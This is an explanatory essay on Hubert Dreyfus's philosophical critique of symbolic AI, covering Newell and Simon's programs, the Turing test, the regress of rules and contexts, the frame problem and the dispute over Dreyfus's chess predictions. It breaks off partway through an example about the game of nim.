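# Dreyfus's critique of symbolic AI and the dispute over judging intelligence by behaviour

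## Symbolic AI and two questions about machine intelligence

Symbolic AI, also called good old-fashioned AI (GOFAI), is an approach to artificial intelligence in which programmers describe a problem in explicit symbols and write rules for manipulating those symbols. It took shape in the mid-1950s. From 1965, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that it would fail because human intelligence does not consist in following rules over symbols. He argued that a program that works by such rules would therefore break down on the ordinary things that people do intelligently every day.

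A separate dispute is about whether a machine that behaved intelligently would therefore be intelligent. Some philosophers think the behaviour would be enough, while others think that how the machine produces it could show that the machine is not intelligent. Both disputes involve a test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Dreyfus accepted that test as a measure for AI, and machines that he was not considering at the time now do well on it.

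### Computers and symbols

A digital computer manipulates discrete symbols. "Discrete" means that each part of the machine is treated as being in one definite state or another. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave the example of a light switch, which passes through intermediate positions but can be treated as simply on or off. He divided the computer into a store, which holds data and the table of instructions; an executive unit, which carries out single operations; and a control, which takes the instructions in the right order. In the instruction 6809430217, for example, the last two digits specify addition and the other eight give two places in the store. The machine adds the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and puts the result back in 4302. Another instruction might send the machine to a different part of the table if some position contains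 a zero, which lets it repeat a sequence of steps until a condition holds.

The digits in a digital computer can stand for quantities, but they can equally stand for chess pieces, words or formulas of logic. With enough storage and speed, and the right program, a digital computer can imitate any other discrete machine. Dreyfus (1972) concluded in *What Computers Can't Do* that a digital computer can in principle reproduce any process that can be spelled out as a series of instructions for manipulating discrete elements. The founders of AI therefore saw finding the instructions as the open problem.

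### Newell and Simon's programs

According to Dreyfus, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began by analysing how students solve logic problems. The students relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search and usually help but sometimes fail. A heuristic for logic might be to try replacing a longer expression with a shorter one. With J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation, Newell and Simon built heuristics into the Logic Theorist, a program for finding proofs in elementary symbolic logic.

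A proof in this sense is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom, an earlier theorem, or something that follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. One such rule, substitution, lets the program replace p with "p or q" in "(p or p) implies p", so long as it does so everywhere in the expression. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, gave the program the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's classic of modern logic, and then the first 52 theorems of its second chapter to prove in order. The program proved 38 of them, about half in under a minute each. It kept every theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. It proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with the earlier results in memory, but could not prove it when the experimenters removed those results. When they put back one helpful theorem, the program succeeded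 in fifteen minutes.

The Logic Theorist showed that a program can find proofs by selective search. The main exhaustive alternative that Newell and colleagues could devise would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in a few minutes. They also took the results as evidence that the program resembles a human problem solver, since people too do better with hints and with problems in a helpful order. That inference seems weaker, because any method that reuses earlier results would show the same pattern. They knew the standard caution that similar function does not imply similar process, but they answered that nobody else had fully specified a mechanism, other than brute force, that could do the job.

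The General Problem Solver, which dates from 1957, was an attempt to apply the heuristics to problems beyond logic, such as getting three missionaries and three cannibals safely across a river. Its central technique is means-ends analysis, which Newell and Simon illustrated with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between the present situation and the goal is distance. A car changes distance, but the car won't work without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but its staff don't know that the parent needs one. The difference is now a lack of communication, and a telephone call can solve that.

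At each step the procedure compares the current situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that type. If something blocks the operation, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. Some differences are harder to remove than others, and removing a hard one can be worthwhile even if it creates an easier one.

The same technique solves equations. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) used the example AX + B = CX + D. The goal is an expression with X alone on the left and no X on the right. The CX on the right is a difference from that goal, so the program subtracts it from both sides and gets (A − C)X + B = D. The B on the left is another difference, and subtracting it gives (A − C)X = D − B. Dividing by A − C, if that is not zero, gives X = (D − B)/(A − C).

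Algebra is an easy case for symbolic AI because the symbols and permitted operations are given in advance. In the nursery-school example, somebody has to sort cars, batteries and telephones by what they change, and recognise that these are the things that matter that morning. Whether rules could do this too is close to the centre of Dreyfus's attack on four assumptions he found behind the whole enterprise.

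### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon stated their programme in its most general form in that 1975 lecture, given when they received the Turing Award, a prize in computer science. They define a physical symbol system as a machine that produces, over time, a changing collection of expressions, which are structures made of symbols. Symbols are physical patterns. The system also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if it designates a process that the system can carry out.

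The hypothesis is that machines of this kind have "the necessary and sufficient means" for acting with general intelligence. By "sufficient" Newell and Simon meant that any large enough symbol system could be organised further to show general intelligence. By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence, people included, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. They took human action as the standard for "general" intelligence, meaning behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. They presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could be false. Working programs counted as evidence of sufficiency, and successful symbolic models of human thinking as evidence of necessity. A machine that reached general intelligence without being a symbol system would therefore refute the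 necessity claim but not the sufficiency claim.

*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a later article by Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, describes an early rival to symbolic AI, a school whose leading figure was Frank Rosenblatt and which used computers to model networks of neurons. Such a network learns to tell patterns apart as the strengths of its connections change. By 1970 only a few poorly funded groups still worked on the idea. A network running on a digital computer also uses discrete symbols in one sense, but no programmer has written rules in which those symbols stand for batteries or theorems. Newell and Simon championed rules of that kind, and Hubert Dreyfus attacked them.

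### The imitation game

Turing begins with the question "Can machines think?" He sees no good way to settle what the words mean, so he quickly replaces it with a question about a game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must say at the end which is which. The interrogator asks them questions, and they type their answers so that their voices don't reveal who they are. A tries to mislead the interrogator and may lie, for instance about the length of his hair. B tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth.

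Turing then has a machine take A's part and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as when the players are a man and a woman. He offers this question in place of the original one. The interrogator may raise almost any subject (Turing's examples are a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet) but cannot ask for a physical demonstration. Turing admitted only digital computers to the game, and he was asking whether any imaginable computer could do well at it, not whether the machines of 1950 could.

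Later in the paper, a man takes B's part. In the version that most people now call the Turing test, which is simpler still, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Copeland (2004) points out in *The Essential Turing* that Turing had sketched a restricted form of the test in an earlier paper, "Intelligent Machinery". The best-known number in the 1950 paper comes from Turing's prediction that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The game's standard is the comparison with the human players, although writers sometimes treat the 70 per cent figure as a pass mark.

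### Two questions

The first question is whether symbol processing can produce intelligent behaviour. The second is whether a machine that behaves intelligently is intelligent. "Intelligent" here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

Behaviour is what a system actually does, such as the answers a pupil wrote in a test. A disposition is what the system, as it now stands, would do in response to a given input. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block specifies a disposition, to a first approximation, by a set of conditionals of the form "if input i occurs, the system emits output o". A capacity adds a condition about the system's internal state, as in "if the system is in state s and input i occurs, it emits o". A pupil who knows the answers but refuses to speak has the capacity to answer but not the disposition. The mechanism is the internal processing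 that leads from input to output. On the behavioural view, the capacity to behave intelligently is sufficient for intelligence, whatever the mechanism.

Someone can accept the behavioural view, that a machine would be intelligent if it behaved intelligently, and still expect that no rule-following program ever will. It is also possible to expect flawless behaviour from such programs but deny that it would amount to intelligence. Block and John Searle both deny that it would. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined a person answering questions in Chinese by following a program, without understanding a word. The table lists both of their positions alongside those of Dreyfus and of Newell and Simon, with an asterisk marking a placement that needs qualifying.

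| | Intelligent behaviour is enough for intelligence | Intelligent behaviour is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol processing can produce intelligent behaviour | Newell and Simon | Block\*, Searle\* |
| Symbol processing cannot produce it | Dreyfus\* | None of these authors |

Newell and Simon fit their cell fairly well. They describe intelligent action as something people can recognise "by its effects", whether or not a human performs it. Their necessity claim concerns mechanism, but only as a prediction about what analysis will find inside intelligent systems. One remark fits less well. A program could try to solve the equation above by producing numbers and testing each in turn, and Newell and Simon say they would not call that an intelligent way to generate solutions. This sounds like a judgement on the mechanism, although a defender of the behavioural view could point out that such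 a program would normally also be much slower.

Dreyfus accepted Turing's test as a working standard but left the behavioural view of intelligence open. He wrote that the test was "just what was needed" as a goal for people building thinking machines and as a criterion for their critics. In the same sentence he allowed that philosophers may doubt whether "merely behavioral similarity" could ever justify calling something intelligent. His pessimism was also narrower than his reputation suggests, because it concerned digital computers. He saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were sufficiently like human ones.

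Block and Searle answer yes to the question about symbol processing only in a limited sense. Block describes a machine that converses by retrieving stored replies, but his argument requires only that this machine be possible in principle. He is willing to call a machine intelligent if it has the right sort of processing. Searle supposes for the sake of argument that the answers in Chinese are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, without predicting that AI will achieve this. He is concerned more with understanding than with intelligence, and he does not object to what he calls weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. Someone could consistently share Dreyfus's doubts about rules and Block's doubts about behaviour, and would belong in the empty cell.

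### Mechanism as evidence and mechanism as criterion

People on both sides of the dispute over the behavioural view can be interested in what goes on inside a machine, and the reasons for that interest are easily confused. One reason, which can be called mechanism as evidence, is that facts about inner workings help to predict behaviour nobody has yet observed. For example, a teacher may learn that a pupil who got every answer right in an arithmetic test had seen the paper beforehand and may have memorised the answers. The discovery matters because it changes how well the teacher expects the pupil to do on new questions. The teacher can then set new questions, and if the pupil does just as well on them, week after week, the suspicion fades.

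If the pupil had instead memorised an answer to every arithmetic question that anyone could ever ask, no new exam paper would expose the memorising. A teacher who still said that this pupil could not really do arithmetic would be using mechanism as a criterion, because the verdict would depend on how the pupil produced the answers rather than on what the answers were. Block defends the corresponding position about intelligence, which he calls psychologism. It holds that two systems could have the same actual and potential behaviour, yet a difference in their information processing could make one fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all.

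Turing compares his game to an oral examination, which examiners use to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". An examiner who is unsure asks more questions, and the answers are more behaviour. Newell and Simon were willing to inspect their programs, and remarked that reading a program in the light of a few runs can reveal why its search becomes unmanageable, without a hundred trials. This too uses mechanism as evidence, and a supporter of the behavioural view can accept every such finding. A discovery about a machine's internal workings counts against the behavioural view only if it would still be a reason to doubt the machine's intelligence after the machine had passed every possible further test.

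## Dreyfus's argument that intelligence is not rule-following

Dreyfus compared how people solve problems with how the programs of his time did, and used the differences to predict what the programs would be unable to do. He came to the subject through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation. RAND recruited Dreyfus to evaluate Newell and Simon's research (Brey, 2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he concluded that people handle information in ways that no digital computer program could, and that AI was probably near its limit without these abilities. He rebuilt the case around four assumptions in *What Computers Can't Do*, which he published in 1972 and revised in 1979 and 1992.

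### Early success, then stagnation

In 1957 Simon said that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Dreyfus reviewed work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found that in most of it researchers had succeeded early with a simple task, made confident forecasts, and then got stuck.

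The most expensive failure was in translation. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger produced a mechanical dictionary, which replaced words one at a time. Over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research, but programs still couldn't use context to choose among a word's possible equivalents. Oettinger came to think the outlook was grim. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who worked on geometry programs, wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. They were not doing so by 1963. Even the Logic Theorist's proofs of 38 of 52 theorems looked less impressive after Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics.

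A few slow years are weak evidence of a permanent limit, because a field can also stall when its computers are small or its next step is hard. Dreyfus compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. The man is closer to the moon, but climbing will never get him there. According to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, Dreyfus rejected the principle that going from simple to complex is "just moving from less to more". Missed forecasts alone could not show that AI research had a permanent limit, so Dreyfus also needed to explain what people do differently.

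### What people do that the programs did not

Dreyfus began with a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that the opponent's rook is undefended, then works through what would follow from pushing a pawn. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in", or seeing at once which part of a situation matters, without listing the alternatives. He called considering possible moves and replies one by one "counting out". To explain zeroing in, he borrowed William James's idea of fringe consciousness, a marginal awareness of things a person isn't attending to, such as a ticking clock that one notices only when it stops. In chess, he thought, cues from all over the board stay on the fringe and make one area look promising or dangerous.

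Simon held that the player must have been searching unconsciously. Dreyfus answered that if the unconscious search is fast and accurate, the player has no reason to switch to slow conscious counting after noticing the rook, and if it is poor, doing the same search consciously shouldn't help much. This argument is not decisive, because engineers often combine a quick, rough filter with a slow, exact check, and both can be searches. The rook is also a weak example, since checking which of at most sixteen enemy pieces lack a defender is a small job. Dreyfus has a stronger case with remarks like "he looks weak over here", for which nobody had a list of things to check.

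Dreyfus's evidence that people can tell the essential from the inessential comes from Newell and Simon's comparison of the General Problem Solver with a person solving the same logic problem. At one point, the person could take either half of an expression of the form "A and B". The person dealt with both halves together, while the program went through a separate cycle for each. Later the person went back and corrected an earlier step, and Newell and Simon admitted that nothing in the program corresponded to this. Dreyfus thought the person had grasped what the steps were for.

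Dreyfus found a stronger example in a version of the program that could plan. Before it ran, Newell, Shaw and Simon sorted its twelve operations into eight "essential" ones, such as turning "P or P" into "P", and four "inessential" ones, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program could then make a rough plan by ignoring the inessential operations. He pointed out that the programmers had done the part that required insight. This seems right, though it leaves open whether another program could do the sorting.

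Ambiguity tolerance is the ability to make a meaning only as precise as the occasion requires. "Stand near me" means one distance when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and quite another when one scientist says it to a colleague at Los Alamos. Neither speaker could give the exact distance or needs to. Dreyfus also used an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a researcher in machine translation. A boy is looking for his toy box, and finds that "the box was in the pen". Any competent reader knows the usual sizes of pens and boxes, and so understands that this is a playpen, not a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought it "utterly chimerical" to supply a computer with an encyclopedia of all such knowledge.

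The last form, perspicuous grouping, combines the other three. A person who knows Cézanne's work can recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by its likeness to a typical one. The paintings may share no single trait, just as relatives can resemble one another in overlapping ways without all having the same nose. Dreyfus contrasted such a person with some brain-injured patients who could recognise a triangle only by counting its sides and recalling that triangles have three. These patients worked through checklists, much as the programs did, and could not cope with everyday life.

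All this describes how thinking appears to the thinker or to an observer, and a process can go on without anyone noticing it. Dreyfus therefore could not rule out hidden searching. He objected that nobody had independent evidence for it, and he asked why researchers still treated every setback as temporary.

### Four assumptions

In 1965 Dreyfus blamed a single assumption, that all thinking consists of simple, definite operations. By 1972 Dreyfus had divided it into four:

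- The biological assumption is that the brain works, probably at the level of neurons, by something like on/off switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works on pieces of information by following formal rules, whether or not the person is aware of them.
- The epistemological assumption is that rules can describe all non-arbitrary behaviour, and that a computer can use those rules to reproduce it.
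- The ontological assumption is that everything relevant to intelligence consists of separate facts, each logically independent of the others and of any particular situation.

The biological assumption drew support from the discovery that neurons fire in all-or-nothing bursts. Dreyfus replied that the bursts alone don't make the brain digital. In a digital machine, each element stands for a definite piece of information. If the brain carries information in the rate of firing, which can vary continuously, it works more like a slide rule. He cited the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought the evidence favored this view. He also argued, without relying on the neuroscience of 1972, that even if neurons were simple switches, a large network of randomly connected switches need not be following anything like a heuristic program.

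Newell and Simon supported the psychological assumption, that the mind runs a program, by comparing a program's steps with what a person said while thinking aloud. They reported that one such program explained everything a subject did, with five exceptions. Dreyfus asked what people would have made of Galileo if he had announced a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. Researchers could dismiss the exceptions as details only if they already knew the assumption was true, but the programs were supposed to be the evidence for it. This charge of circularity is fair against the more confident statements that Dreyfus quotes. It is weaker against those who treat the assumption as a working hypothesis, which he accepted as normal science so long as researchers were willing to give it up.

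Dreyfus also thought that psychologists were using the word "information" in two senses. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory, information measures how much a message narrows down the possibilities, so a meaningful message can contain as much of it as gibberish. The mind takes in meaningful things and responds to them, but this doesn't show that it processes information in Shannon's sense or that it does so by following a program.

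### Describing behaviour and producing it

Someone who gives up the psychological assumption can still believe in symbolic AI. Even if people don't follow rules, rules could still describe what they do, and a computer could then follow those rules. Dreyfus regarded this second assumption, the epistemological assumption, as the harder one to refute.

Dreyfus first distinguished describing behaviour from producing it. A planet accelerates towards the sun at a rate inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the sun, so its path satisfies a differential equation. An astronomer can solve this equation to predict where Mars will be next year, but Mars doesn't solve it in order to move. The sun's gravity pulls on Mars, which would move in the same way if nobody had ever written the equation down.

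Dreyfus also gave the example of a cyclist, who can stay upright by following a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this formula. They shift their weight when they feel themselves falling. The formula describes the cyclist's competence, or what the cyclist manages to do, but does not explain the performance, or what goes on in the cyclist's body or mind.

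These examples show that a rule can fit someone's behaviour without the person following it, even unconsciously. They do not refute the epistemological assumption, because an engineer could put the formula into a robot, which might ride perfectly well by calculating what the cyclist does by feel. Dreyfus saw this and asked what reason anyone had to expect such formulas for conversation or problem solving.

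One argument that intelligence follows rules was that the human body obeys physical laws, so a large enough computer could in principle calculate everything a person will do. Dreyfus accepted that this calculation was possible in principle. He imagined a device made of chemical solutions that does some of the brain's work by settling into equilibrium. A digital computer could simulate the device by solving the equations for the chemicals, perhaps over centuries, but the chemicals themselves would not have gone through the computer's steps. The computer would also be working with information about chemicals, whereas AI researchers were looking for rules about things like rooks and playpens. Dreyfus argued that physics gives no reason to believe that those rules exist. He also thought that simulating a whole brain this way was impossible in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving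 them would take too long.

Linguistics offered better support, because Noam Chomsky and his colleagues had found formal rules for much of a speaker's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Dreyfus called this a real success, but one that concerns competence and leaves out how people use sentences on particular occasions. "The idea is in the pen" sounds odd by itself but makes sense in a conversation about promising authors. A program with rules about which objects fit into which pens would have to reject the sentence or guess. A programmer could add rules for how to break those rules, but Dreyfus thought that speakers could break the new rules too and still be understood.

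Dreyfus admitted that people might be wrong to feel that they could go on breaking rules indefinitely and still be understood. He therefore looked for an argument that did not depend on how using language feels.

### The regress of rules and facts

The argument comes from Wittgenstein, who used it about rules, and Dreyfus extended it to facts and contexts. In numbered steps it runs roughly as follows:

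1. Suppose that all intelligent behaviour comes from applying rules to facts.
2. A rule applies in some situations and not in others, so applying it intelligently requires recognising the situation.
3. By premise 1, recognising the situation means applying a further rule to facts.
4. A situation contains indefinitely many facts, and which of them matter depends on a wider context.
5. By premise 1 again, recognising the wider context means applying another rule to facts, and by premise 4 the relevance of those facts depends on a still wider context.
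6. So nobody could apply any rule without first applying infinitely many others.
7. People do behave intelligently, and in a finite time.
8. Therefore premise 1 is false.

In his lecture *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, Dreyfus (1998) used a story from the AI researcher Eugene Charniak, who wanted a program to answer questions about stories as well as a four-year-old does. It is Jack's birthday, and Penny and Janet have gone to buy presents. Janet chooses a kite. Penny tells her not to, because Jack has a kite and "will make you take it back". Working out which kite "it" refers to is a good everyday test.

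A simple rule for pronouns would pick the last kite mentioned, which is the one Jack already owns. A child knows that the pronoun means the new one. So the programmer adds a rule that people don't want two of the same thing and will return the second. That rule is false of money, marbles and biscuits, so the programmer must list these as exceptions. But a person can have too many marbles, so the exception needs its own exception, and so on. Deciding which facts are relevant causes the same trouble. Jack may well want another kite if his old one is torn, but it makes no difference to the story if the old one is red. To know this, a program needs to know what kites are for, and perhaps also that Jack doesn't collect red ones.

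### Does the regress show that rules cannot suffice?

A computer easily avoids one half of the regress, the regress of rules. When Turing's machine receives an instruction to add, its wiring makes it obey without looking up a rule for how to do so. Dreyfus agreed that on any view there is a level at which rules are "simply applied". The regress of rules therefore shows that in both people and computers some rules must operate without reference to other rules, which is no obstacle to AI.

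The other half of the argument concerns relevance. A computer could handle relevance if some facts had the same significance in every situation, because it could respond to those facts automatically, as a card reader responds to a hole in a card, and build up everything else from them. Dreyfus held that the human world contains no such facts. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had used "being at home" as an example of something a program could represent, and had defined a situation as the complete state of affairs at an instant. Dreyfus objected that a person can be at home while in the back garden, and can be inside a house he owns without being at home if he hasn't moved in yet. Being at home depends on ownership, habits and purposes, so a physical arrangement of people and walls is not enough to define it.

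The example shows that "at home" doesn't mean "inside the house", but it leaves open whether a more complicated set of facts would suffice. The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which the regress assumes without proving. Dreyfus himself said that fully refuting the epistemological assumption would require an argument that the world cannot be analysed into determinate data.

Even if premise 4 is true, a program might not need to settle the context before looking at the facts. It could guess the context, use the guess to interpret the facts, and change the guess if they fit badly. Dreyfus worried about circularity, because the meaning of each word depends on the context and the context depends on the words. But things that depend on each other can often be worked out together. For example, the equations x = 1 + y/2 and y = 1 + x/2 can be solved by starting from the guess y = 0. The first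 equation then gives x = 1, the second gives y = 1.5, the first gives x = 1.75, and further rounds bring both numbers as close as one likes to 2. Mutual dependence is therefore not enough to make a calculation impossible, though this example doesn't show that anyone could write the rules for revising an interpretation of a story.

Dreyfus came close to this reply when he noted that people usually enter a situation with expectations carried over from a moment ago, which they then adjust. He asked how this process could start, and suggested that babies respond by instinct to a few things, such as smiles. He wrote that giving a computer some initial reflexes and letting it learn "might be a way out of the context recognition problem". His reservations were that nobody in AI was working on this approach and nobody could explain how a child gets from fixed responses to an adult's flexible understanding.

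Neither reservation rules out this route. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, complained that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to think that none could. The complaint predates the 1972 book but fits this part of it quite well.

The argument also seems to hold machines to a higher standard than people. In 1965 Dreyfus discussed betting on horses, where any number of things might affect a race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. A machine that considered every possibility would never finish, and a machine that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. But most bettors don't know about the allergy either, and Dreyfus conceded that a machine given only the ordinary facts might do better than an average handicapper. To match people, a program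 needs to be right about as often as they are, and a finite set of rules with some gaps might achieve that.

The regress shows that adding rules about when to use other rules can't be the whole solution, but it doesn't show that rules cannot suffice. It also gives a good explanation of why programmers who tried to write down everyday understanding found that the task kept growing.

### Common-sense knowledge and the frame problem

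AI researchers came to call their version of this difficulty the common-sense knowledge problem. The problem was how to give a machine the ordinary understanding that everyone has and hardly anyone states. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, thought at first the problem was mainly one of quantity. He estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million should be enough for a very great intelligence. He invited doubters to multiply the figures by ten. He also saw how hard it was to organise the facts so that a program could find the right ones in time. By 1982 he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

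Dreyfus thought the list was so long because the programmers were trying to turn a skill into a set of beliefs. Dreyfus (1992) explained in *What Computers Still Can't Do* that since 1979 he had regarded common sense as a kind of know-how. People understand a birthday party against a background of skills, practices and concerns that they have never put into words. This background determines which facts are relevant and how people apply a rule. In the 1998 lecture Dreyfus used the example of water. Young children know a great deal about how it spills, splashes and soaks into things because they have played with it, and a written theory of what they know would be enormously complicated. Dreyfus acknowledged that he had lacked an argument that facts and rules could not represent such skills. He later relied on Stuart's account of how people acquire them.

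The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is related but began as something narrower. A program that uses logic to reason about actions must represent both what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Painting a box, for example, changes its colour but does not move or empty it. With 50 actions and 200 properties, a programmer might have to write close to 10,000 statements, nearly all of them specifying that an action has no effect on a property. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless an action changes them.

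Philosophers later used the name "frame problem" for the broader question of how a system can tell which of its beliefs a new event affects without going through all of them. In this sense, the frame problem overlaps with the common-sense knowledge problem. When Janet picks up the kite, a program has to work out that this bears on what Jack already owns and not on what Penny had for breakfast. The problems are still distinct, because a program could be very good at revising its beliefs but lack the fact that children are disappointed by duplicate presents, while another could store that fact and fail to find it when it mattered. Dreyfus's regress of contexts is mainly about the second kind of failure. His argument about know-how suggests that some of what is missing is not factual knowledge.

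### Four kinds of intelligent activity

If the difficulty for programs is determining what is relevant, they should do well wherever someone has determined it in advance. In 1965 Dreyfus used this idea to sort intelligent activities into four areas and predict how far digital computers would get in each.

| Area | Examples | What the activity involves | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
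| Associationistic | Memorising nonsense syllables; word-by-word translation | Repetition, without regard to meaning or context | Computers can do it |
| Non-formal | Riddles; everyday language; recognising varied or distorted patterns | Meaning and context that nobody has made explicit | Computers cannot do it |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses; checkers; some branches of logic | Explicit rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Computers can do it |
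| Complex formal | Chess; go; harder mathematical proofs | Explicit rules, but too many possibilities to calculate them all | Computers can do it only to a small extent |

The classification explains the early history of AI well. Most of the successes came from simple formal activities, and researchers then moved on to complex formal ones, which look similar. Since people manage these by zeroing in, programmers had to imitate informal judgement, for example by writing rules for when a chess piece is in "danger". Dreyfus argued that a good definition of danger would have to mention other features of the position, and that these in turn depend on which pieces are in danger.

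The table has a weakness as a forecast because it sorts activities largely by how people carry them out, and a machine may not need to do them the same way. Dreyfus recognised this for chess, where he called the obstacle "only a practical objection" because a machine could in principle calculate every line of play. Computers now beat the best human players at chess and go.

### What is principle and what is prediction

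Dreyfus moved between two kinds of claim, sometimes on the same page. One was a prediction, based on about ten years of results. In both 1965 and 1972 he wrote that only experiment could settle how far clever heuristics could go in approximating human results, and that the recent slowdown suggested the boundary "may be near".

Dreyfus presented the claim about non-formal activities as a matter of principle. He argued that what is relevant in everyday life is open-ended, while a digital computer can accept only explicit, unambiguous data, so nobody can give it the information it would need. In 1965 he concluded that machines for such activities "could not be digital computers". That has turned out to be false. Digital computers now translate ordinary prose and recognise distorted images, mostly using networks that learned from examples. His argument did not distinguish digital computers in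 general from programs whose rules somebody has written, and his examples bear only on those programs.

Dreyfus stated the claim more carefully in 1992. He now claimed that the symbolic AI research programme had reached a dead end and that there was no reason to think it could ever succeed. He wrote that its failure did not prove symbolic AI impossible, and that nobody had found such a proof. He called the programme "degenerating", the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for one that begins with impressive results in a small area, but whose methods then repeatedly fail on important cases.

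Kenaw (2008), in *Hubert L. Dreyfus's Critique of Classical AI and its Rationalist Assumptions*, argues that AI researchers unintentionally tested the rationalist theory that the mind works by formal rules, and that their failure falsified it. Dreyfus had said something similar in 1965, when he called the work a "crucial experiment". But the experiment tested both whether the mind follows rules and whether programmers could discover them. The people in Plato's dialogues could not define piety, even though they seemed able to recognise it. As Dreyfus tells the story, Plato concluded that they knew the rules and had forgotten them. A defender of symbolic AI can similarly reply that people follow rules of common sense that they cannot state. The failure of the programs does not refute that reply, although it becomes less convincing the longer researchers search without finding the rules.

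## Chess and the replies from AI researchers

Dreyfus lost a chess game to a computer, but he never predicted that no computer would beat a ten-year-old at chess. In a popular story, he made that prediction in the 1960s and then lost. AI researchers told the story for decades as a reason not to take him seriously. Some of them also wrote careful replies to him, which deserve more attention than the chess game.

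### The ten-year-old and MacHack

The story that Dreyfus said no computer could beat a ten-year-old at chess goes back to his 1965 report, which discussed a program that Newell, Shaw and Simon had developed in 1958. Dreyfus wrote that the program played poor but legal chess, and that in its last official game, in October 1960, it "was beaten in 35 moves by a 10-year-old novice". Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, traced how this report of a single game became a forecast about all computers. In 1966 The New Yorker printed Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion within ten years alongside Dreyfus's view that computers "can't, and won't", without making clear whether this meant within the ten years or ever. By 1997 Newsweek was telling its readers that Dreyfus had ruled out any computer ever beating a ten-year-old.

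In 1967 Dreyfus played against MacHack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, a former MIT undergraduate. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged the game and, as he put it, had the pleasure of watching Dreyfus lose badly. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the moves with a line from Dreyfus's 1965 report, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

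Papert had a good answer to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Dreyfus had used the weakness of existing programs as evidence that AI was close to its limit. If he now said that MacHack was not a significant advance because it played only creditable tournament chess, then researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves, as he had suggested they were. If he admitted that he had been wrong about chess, he needed to explain why anyone should trust the same kind of evidence about translation or vision. Dreyfus could reply that chess has explicit rules and everyday language does not. He would then keep his claim about language but give up the argument from slow progress, which had relied heavily on chess.

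As late as 2017, the philosopher Daniel Dennett told the BBC that Dreyfus had said computers would never play good chess because they lack intuition. The two had argued about this on live television in 1997, the day after IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Dreyfus said then that he had always held that computers could in principle play world-champion chess.

Martin and Williams checked this claim too and found it only partly right. The 1965 report said that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, which covers chess. But a table in the same report listed chess among "uncomputable games".

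### Ways to compute a game

Martin and Williams reconstruct Dreyfus's reasoning for calling chess "uncomputable" as an argument by elimination. To master chess in practice, a computer would have to trace every possible line of play to the end, use a mathematical shortcut that makes tracing unnecessary, or use heuristics to discard most lines and calculate only the promising ones. Dreyfus thought none of these would work, so he concluded that chess is not computable in practice.

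Dreyfus was right about the first option, searching every possible game. A player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, so there are about 1,000 ways to play a move and a reply, and about 10^120 ways to play a game of 40 such pairs. Claude Shannon published this estimate in 1950. Martin and Williams cite his figure of 10^90 years for a computer running at one megahertz to work through all these games. Dividing 10^120 by a million games a second gives a longer time, about 10^106 years.

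Nim shows what a shortcut would look like. Two players take turns removing matches from several rows. A player may take any number of matches, but only from one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. A computer could trace every line of play in a small game of nim, but it doesn't have to. It can write the number of matches in each row as a sum of fours, twos and ones, and count how often each appears. With rows of 3, 4 and 5, the count is:

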